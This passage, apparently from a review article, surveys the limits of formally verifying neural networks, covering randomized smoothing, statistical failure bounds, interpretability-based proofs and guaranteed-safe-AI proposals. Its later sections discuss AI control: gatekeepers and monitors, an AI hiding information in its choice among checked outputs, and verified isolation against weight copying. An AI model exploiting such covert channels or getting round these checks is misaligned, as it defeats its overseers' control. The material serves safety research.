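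Both figures are the best results, not averages. Such gains matter when a problem is close to the time limit, but they do not change the exponential worst case. If every split doubles the number of cases, a verifier that is 1.9 times faster cannot quite handle one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

### How large are the verified networks?

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,270 times as many, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. Leading AI companies usually do not publish the sizes of their newest models. At four bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 4,000 GB, while the GPU that α,β-CROWN used has 24 GB of memory.

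The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark are much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The properties allow each pixel of a given image to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Most proofs for large image classifiers concern small changes to chosen inputs. The 18 properties for VGG-16 allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Each proof guarantees the classification only for the allowed changes to its chosen image, not for other photographs. Some proofs, such as those in the cersyve benchmark, cover every state of a control system within fixed limits, but the cersyve networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

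The sentence classifiers come closest to language models, but the proofs cover only a small network that runs after the language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network, which has 128 ReLUs, classifies that list. One classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. The input region is a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found violations in 662, though a violating point need not correspond to any real sentence.

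## Can a weaker or different guarantee avoid the hardness?

The hardness results apply to a verifier that must decide whether a given network satisfies a property on every input in a region. Some researchers pursue weaker or different goals. They certify a smoothed version of the network, bound how often the network fails on random inputs, use an understanding of its weights to prove a bound on its accuracy, or look for explanations that are less rigorous than proofs.

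### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier that adds random noise to an input x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this technique before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact one for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

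Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, pA the probability that f gives the most likely label A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then returns A for every input closer to x than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

measured in Euclidean distance. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64.

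The proof for two labels considers the worst possible f. Moving the input by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return A with probability pA on noisy copies of x, the one whose probability of returning A drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so this value is a lower bound for every such classifier. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers this bound from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

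This argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size and architecture. It avoids the hardness because it certifies the vote, not f itself. For example, the network g + s from the first section exceeds 2 only in a narrow spike around (0.005, 0.005, 0.005). Suppose f labels an input "safe" if this network's output is at most 2 and "unsafe" otherwise, and the noise has σ = 0.1. A noisy copy of the spike's centre lands where the output exceeds 2 less than once in 300,000 tries, so f will probably label all of 10,000 copies "safe". That result certifies the vote within a radius of 0.32 around the centre, even though f labels the centre itself "unsafe".

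Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error, usually 0.1%. Even if every sample agrees, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 4.3σ with a million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image, which took 110 seconds. Their classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and on 12% at radius 3. For scale, a change of length 1 can move one pixel value across its full range of 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

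Larger classifiers have improved these results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a system that removes the noise with an image-generating model before classifying. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the system reached 64.4% at radius 0.5 but 0% at radius 2, which is beyond the limit of 3.2σ. Doubling the noise lowered the result at radius 0.5 to 47.8% and raised the result at radius 2 to 24.0%. Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each input and use a second vote to certify that choice. After further training, their method reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. On smaller images, it took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

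Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee again to reduce computation. They replace the certificate with a faster test, calibrated on unlabelled examples. The calibration guarantees that on at most 5% of future inputs, on average, the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed, but it provides no guarantee for any particular image. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test approved 56% of images and needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs.

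Smoothing also works on text, with random word replacements as the noise. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) smoothed a detector of harmful prompts based on the language model GPT-4o. They certified that its verdict would stay the same if up to about two tokens (words or word fragments) were changed, on average. The certificate does not cover the text a model writes. Chen and colleagues note that adding 20 tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. No sensible detector could therefore give the same verdict after every such change.

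Smoothing is much weaker when an attacker may change every pixel slightly, as in many of the competition problems in the previous section. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 8/255 of its range moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 12.2. Smoothing with 100,000 samples can certify a distance of at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

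Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees a fixed radius of this kind for every classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that methods that use only the probability of the correct label cannot certify useful accuracy against per-pixel changes much larger than 1/√d. A method could avoid this second limit by using more information about f.

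### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if n draws produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 draws, this is 0.1%. The bound doesn't depend on the network's size or require access to its weights.

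Random sampling can bound how often a network fails, but it doesn't guarantee that the property holds on every input. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system that handles ten million requests a day fails about 10,000 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion random draws without a failure.

The bound also does not protect against someone who looks for failures. A million random tests of g + s will probably miss the spike and give a correct bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the fraction of the box that violates the property, but an attacker who knows the weights can use them to find a violation directly.

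Even without an attacker, the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold. The researchers used school science questions to set a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B that would limit errors to 20% of the questions it answered. When they applied the same threshold to questions that invite common misconceptions, the model got about half of its answers wrong, exceeding the limit by 29.6 percentage points.

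Researchers have applied statistical certification to language models. *Lumos* (2025), for example, draws prompts from a specified distribution and calculates a confidence interval for the share of acceptable responses. A typical requirement is that at least 99% of responses to prompts designed to elicit harm are safe. By the formula above, 299 safe responses in a row would establish this with 95% confidence. The difficult part is choosing a distribution that represents the prompts people will send.

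When there are thousands of responses, another language model often has to judge which ones count as failures, and it also makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for these mistakes by comparing the model's judgements with a small set of human labels. For example, if the judge detects 80% of failures and reports none in n responses, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Uncertainty about the 80% raises it further.

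The bound on the failure rate also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation based on Hoeffding's inequality, and acknowledges that the inequality can greatly overestimate the failure rate. After 10,000 tests with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.2%, while the 3/n rule gives 0.03%. A regulator would also have to accept that a fixed share of certificates, such as 5%, may be wrong.

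Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, aim to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. The model chooses each token at random, so the same prompt can produce many answers. These answers form a tree, with one branch for each possible next token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. Unlike the sampling bound, this one holds with certainty.

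The search follows branches that look likely to lead to harm. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one, while the search proved that the probability was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the true probability were that low, sampling would need about 1.7 million answers on average to find a harmful one.

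A few examples are enough to prove that the risk is not zero, just as they are enough to prove that a property is violated. But showing that the model is safe would require a better upper bound on the risk, which the search for examples does not provide.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network uses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, rather than proving that the model is always right.

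The models' attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number dominates, and the model copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues turned this description of how the models work into 102 proof strategies, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The table shows four of the strategies, with averages over the 151 models.

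| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on a convexity argument about attention. For the input (5, 40, 12, 30), for example, it checks simpler inputs such as (5, 40, 5, 30) and (12, 40, 12, 30), which keep the largest and last numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The proof loses some accuracy because it also assumes the worst ordering of the numbers.

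The third proof is shorter because it considers fewer combinations, but it loses more accuracy because it assumes that different parts of the model are at their worst at the same time. The triangle relaxation has the same weakness. For example, y + (−y) is always 0, but if y lies between 0 and 10, bounding the two terms separately gives a lower bound of −10. The correction moves the predictable part of one term into the other before bounding them, which gives the exact answer of 0 in this example.

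An average accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, so the proof does not guarantee that the model is right on an input chosen by an attacker. Training gave these models a regular structure, which the researchers found. Short proofs for such models are compatible with coNP-hardness, because that result concerns the hardest networks.

Small errors are the main obstacle to extending this method. Attention multiplies several weight matrices, and Gross and colleagues could replace each by a much simpler matrix with little loss of accuracy. But unless a proof accounts for how the errors interact, it has to allow for the worst combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

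Later work has faced the same obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations (a task from algebra) gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. But people had to write each proof by hand. The paper describes how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a model that describes a network's activity in many layers with one list of features.

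At each layer, such a proof multiplies the previous error by the layer's Lipschitz constant and adds a new error. If the constant were 3 and each new error were 0.01, the bound would reach about 33 after eight layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the paper obtained useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

A proof based on an explanation also depends on whether the explanation matches the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find parts of image classifiers that provably behave like the full network throughout an input region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) checks the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff bounded how much each simplified network can differ from the layer it represents when words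 are replaced with synonyms. The difference grew in later layers. Training with the verifier reduced the proved bound for one layer by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20. Verifiers could not handle the whole model, so each layer was analysed separately.

### Explanations that are not proofs

If some safe networks have no short proof of safety, they might still have a short explanation of why they are safe. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a precise conjecture of this kind. It develops the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

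The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and always give different outputs for different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,024 of them would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit can still have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

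According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, it accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation.

The first condition resembles the requirement that every safe network has a short proof. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is also coNP-hard. Given a logical formula in n variables, we can build a circuit that reads their values from its first n input bits, leaves the input unchanged if the formula is true, and flips the last n bits if it is false. This circuit has the property exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. If the checker rejected every circuit without the property, the explanations it accepts would be short proofs for a coNP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP.

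The second condition avoids this conclusion because it allows mistakes. A circuit that ignores its first n bits and shuffles the rest with no visible pattern has the property with a probability of about 37%. There may be no further evidence of whether a particular circuit of this kind has the property, so a checker that accepts every circuit with the property will probably also accept many without it. The conjecture can therefore be true even if NP ≠ coNP.

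These mistakes are a serious weakness for safety. The limit on them applies only to random circuits, so the checker could be wrong about any number of circuits that someone designed or trained. An accepted explanation would be evidence that a circuit has the property, but would not rule out an input that violates it.

The Alignment Research Center is interested in the conjecture because a trained network's good performance is also a surprising fact that should have an explanation. It hopes to use such explanations, even if people can't read them, to detect unusual behaviour and estimate the risk of rare failures. The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that the centre formulated the conjecture in 2023 and that the centre's research agenda partly depends on it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption,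 the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

The Alignment Research Center has since shifted its research towards the matching sampling principle, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes as now central to the centre's agenda. *Low probability estimation* explains the principle as a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. In experiments, methods that used the network's internals were better than simple sampling at estimating how likely such failures are, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that existing estimates for language models carry no guarantee of accuracy.

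## Do the lower bounds rule out verified assurance for frontier AI models?

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone runs it. Critics doubt that such proofs are possible, mainly because nobody can define "harmless" precisely or predict in enough detail how an AI system's actions will affect the world. The theorems on the hardness of verification don't rule out all such proofs, though they seem to support the critics' doubts.

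### Proposals for provably safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI system more intelligent than people, because no system can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People would not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, since a small program can check the proof. One checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of code.

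Tegmark and Omohundro propose to verify ordinary code rather than today's language models, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy". In their plan, a neural network first learns how to perform a task. AI systems then rewrite what it has learned as code with a proof of safety, and special hardware runs only code that has such a proof. They expect the code to perform as well as the network, because they think the strength of neural networks lies in learning rather than execution. Nobody has yet converted a large language model in this way. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to express all its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control. They hope that mechanistic interpretability will offer another route.

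Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches, each with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

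"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Standardised tests are at level 2. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it has covered after a finite time. At level 10, the verifier provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

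### From "NP-hard" to "cannot be verified"

The NP-hardness of verification does not imply that large models cannot be verified. NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must work for every network, and a frontier model is a single network. Its size does not determine whether it can be verified either, since most verifiers have done better on a large image classifier than on a tiny drone controller.

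The lower bounds do not rule out a proof for frontier models, because no theorem shows that these models are among the hard cases. The hardness proofs use networks that encode formulas or graphs, and even the result about random noise starts from such a network.

A developer can also choose a model and its proof together, which may be much easier than finding a proof for a given model. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factor an arbitrary 600-digit number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can multiply two 300-digit primes and publish the product with its factors. Someone choosing a maximum-cut network can likewise pick a bipartite graph, for which the tightest bound has a one-line proof.

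However, the chosen model also has to be useful. Image classifiers produced by certified training have been less accurate than ordinary ones, and nobody has trained a competitive language model together with a proof of a broad safety property. Hardness theorems do not settle whether a highly capable model with a short safety proof exists, or whether a developer could find one.

There is no evidence that trained frontier models are easy cases either. Most of the successful proofs for large classifiers cover small changes to one image, whereas a safety property for a language model would have to cover every prompt that users might write. Convex relaxations also tend to become looser as networks get deeper, and splitting the problem to tighten them can produce exponentially many cases. A malicious developer could also build in a flaw that no efficient test detects.

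The argument from NP-hardness therefore fails, but its conclusion could still be true of the models that companies train today.

### Arguments from undecidability

Rice's theorem seems to be an even stronger obstacle. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if P is any program that never sends email, and Q is a program that runs P and then sends an email, Q sends an email exactly when P stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether a program sends email would therefore also solve the halting problem.

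Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws on incompleteness, unverifiability and incomputability to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, where complete control means predicting all of a system's actions and ensuring that it meets every safety requirement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that even if someone built a safe system, proving its safety would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such a proof would still hold after the next revision of physics. Goertzel also suspects that any provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computation, an objection about computational resources rather than undecidability.

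Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed model with bounded input. A model that takes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length. The problem is decidable because an algorithm could in principle try them all, although no computer could finish the search.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from finiteness, but reach the opposite conclusion. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a system with no proof of safety must have some way to violate the safety property, and that a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem puts no useful limit on the length of the proof, which might be a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ test results, far too long for anyone to write down.

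Agents are harder to verify because a model that runs in a loop, saves notes and writes programs may never stop. With unlimited memory and exact arithmetic, even a ReLU network of width 4, applied repeatedly, can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it will ever reach a forbidden state. Real memory is finite, but one gigabyte has 2^(8 billion) possible states, too many to check one by one.

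Even so, a designer can choose a system whose behaviour is easy to prove safe for all time. Suppose that a small ReLU network controls the temperature of a room, and let x be the difference from the target in degrees. At each step, the network computes

u(x) = ½·max(0, x) − ½·max(0, −x) = x/2,

and the heating system reduces the difference by this amount. The weather then changes the temperature by at most 1 degree in either direction. If x starts between −4 and 4, the next difference is at most 4/2 + 1 = 3 degrees. The temperature therefore never moves more than 4 degrees from the target, however long the system runs.

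The range from −4 to 4 is a certificate that lets the verifier check one step instead of an unlimited run. For more complex controllers, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, proposes neural certificates. A second network learns a function that helps to prove the first one safe, such as a Lyapunov function, which decreases as a system approaches a stable state. Checking the certificate still means proving a property of neural networks, so it can be hard, but the verifier doesn't have to follow the system for an unlimited time.

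*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and at least as capable as people in all cases. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate.

The halting problem illustrates this kind of limit. Suppose a program D runs the system to check whether D will ever stop. If the system outputs "yes", D runs forever. If it outputs "no" or "unknown", D stops. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an accurate system has to output "unknown", and D stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can work out that D stops, but the system cannot output "yes" without being wrong.

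This limit is compatible with safety. A verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be sound, and a cautious developer can reject any system that gets this result, although some of the rejected systems will be safe.

### Stating the property

A fast, complete verifier for networks of any size would remove the complexity barrier, but users would still have to specify which property to prove.

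Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Advice to stop taking a medicine might save one patient and kill another. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

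A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop being a good one once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For instance, if the rule bans a list of dangerous words, a system can follow it by describing a weapon in other words.

Another option is to train a second network, H, to score how harmful an answer is. The requirement that H score every answer below 0.5 is then a formal property of the two networks together. But proving this property would not show that every answer is harmless, because H could wrongly score a harmful answer below 0.5.

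The problem already exists for image classifiers. Ideally, a property would cover all the images the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no mathematical definition. Researchers therefore use small regions around known images. The standard format for properties is also limited to one network at a time, so a property that compares two networks needs special tools.

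It can be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of its parts. For example, a collision can be defined in terms of positions, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives a simple example in which a neural network controls a car that follows another car. Let v be the speed at which the gap closes and B a fixed braking rate. The proof has three parts:

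- The network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B).
- This remains true after converting between physical units and the numbers that the network uses.
- A car that brakes in this way never hits the car in front.

At v = 20 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be larger than 40 metres. A neural network verifier can prove the first part and a theorem prover that handles equations of motion can prove the last, so the network verifier doesn't need to model the road.

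Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are already easy to state, such as the requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. They argue that this would bring large benefits before anyone can specify "don't harm humans".

### How accurate must the world model be?

The proof for the car assumes the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes, the proof no longer applies. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, considers this kind of gap the main weakness of the approach. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified its onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

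Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen. In the room example, the only assumption about the weather is that it changes the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, so no forecast is needed, and the proof covers everything within that limit.

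It is hard to find a limit that is both true and useful. Suppose that an open window can change the temperature by 3 degrees. Starting from a difference of 4, the next difference could be 4/2 + 3 = 5, so the proof fails. If we raise the limit in the model to 3 degrees, the model is correct again, but we can prove only that the difference stays within 6 degrees. A model in which anything can happen is always correct, but we can't prove anything with it.

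Biology is a harder test, where Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that machines that make DNA never produce dangerous sequences. In her reply, Ammann proposes comparing every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If any pair might let the virus enter a cell, the machine would refuse to make the DNA. She accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

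In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Comparing proteins would require much less knowledge than simulating the human body, but Ammann calls it too hard for current methods, and nobody has shown that it would catch every dangerous sequence.

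Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only has to predict that one plan will work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan and every outcome that the specification forbids. This is the same asymmetry as between finding a violation and proving that none exists.

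The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The guarantee should also account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

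One response is to prove safety for only a short time ahead. Ammann's reply describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier shows that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover for the next two steps. A monitor also compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and hands control to the backup if the two don't match.

Such a monitor would be useful even if the guarantee were real, contrary to the same critical comment on her reply, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor can test. However, the monitor helps only if there is still time to recover. A car can often pull over, but nobody can take back weapon instructions once a chatbot has given them.

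Ammann does not expect guaranteed safe AI to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She sees better prospects in areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In her reply, she aims to contain systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. In another comment, on the Alignment Forum version of the reply, a reader asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Her concession about chatbots narrows the dispute considerably, because the best-known frontier models are general-purpose systems that communicate in language.

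### Proofs about single outputs

A developer can also leave the model unverified and check each of its outputs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, a gatekeeper blocks every output that the verifier does not approve. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid together with a proof that no line will overload.

The verifier no longer has to consider every prompt, because the proposed schedule is fixed. It must still consider every level of demand and every equipment failure that the world model allows, and finding a proof that covers all these cases can be hard. But the AI system can look for a schedule that has a short proof, just as a developer can look for a network that has one.

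Critics also worry that an AI system could hide a harmful message or effect in an output that passes the check. If 1,024 schedules all meet the specification, the choice among them can convey 10 bits of information. In reply, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But this brings back the original difficulty, because ruling out every other solution is coNP-hard in general. Ammann also suggests a weaker alternative, which is to limit how much information the choice can convey.

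### Proofs for the software around a model

ARIA's programme has moved towards a more tractable target. It originally aimed to show that gatekeepers could make frontier AI safe enough for critical uses, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

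The May 2026 plan moves £18 million from that work to open-source tools for formal models and proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. One idea is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA did not give computational hardness as a reason for these changes. But cybersecurity avoids some of the problems above, because many of its properties are easy to state and most of the relevant world consists of computers.

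Ammann reports that formally verified components, such as the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Testers made these attempts in HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran about a decade ago. But the effort formal verification requires has historically scaled poorly with the size of the software. Existing proof tools were also designed for people, so ARIA is funding new ones that many AI agents can use in parallel.

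AI has already begun to reduce the effort. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported in September 2025 that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* later achieved a 350-fold speedup over manual verification on a task that involved translating code between two proof languages, from Rocq to Lean. People had to define a correct translation only once, and that definition applied to every piece of code.

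Rice's theorem applies to software in general, but these proofs succeed because people usually write programs that can be understood. Tegmark and Omohundro note that good programmers have an argument for why their code is correct and divide large programs into functions they can verify separately. Training a neural network does not produce an argument for why the network is correct.

Verified software can protect against an AI system without any proof about the system itself. Suppose a proof shows that an isolated computer never opens a connection to the internet, whatever program runs on it. The proof covers every program, including the AI, so it holds even if the AI is much more intelligent than the people who wrote the software. The same approach could prevent anyone without the right key from copying a model's weights.

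Such proofs do not restrict what an AI can do through the channels it is allowed to use. For example, a verified email program still delivers fraudulent messages. The proofs also depend on the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

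### What better provers can change

AI systems can now write very long proofs. In 2026, Anthropic used Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems.

Finding a proof faster does not necessarily make it shorter. Tegmark and Omohundro describe proof search as a search among strings of symbols, whose number grows exponentially with length. If a proof consists of 100 binary choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidates. If a prover can divide the task into two independent halves, it has to search only 2 · 2⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, candidates, but the finished proof still contains 100 choices.

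If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof in any format. Other networks may have short proofs that current verifiers miss. In the network of separate triangles, for example, treating each triangle on its own avoids an exponentially large proof tree. A strong AI prover might find similar shortcuts in trained networks. So far, the best evidence that training can create the structure these shortcuts need comes from very small transformers.

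Even a proof of polynomial length may be too long to check for a frontier model. If the length grew with the square of the number of parameters, the proof for a model with a trillion parameters would have about 10²⁴ steps. At 10¹⁵ steps per second, a computer would take more than 30 years to check it.

Provers could also help developers to design systems that are easy to verify, or to improve a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for situations where two proposed specifications disagree, so people can decide which one they meant.

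A proof checker can't make that decision, because it confirms only that the proof matches the specification. Ammann therefore expects people to focus on checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. AI can help with this too, but how much people can rely on that help depends on how well aligned the AI is, which her plan lists among the programme's open questions.
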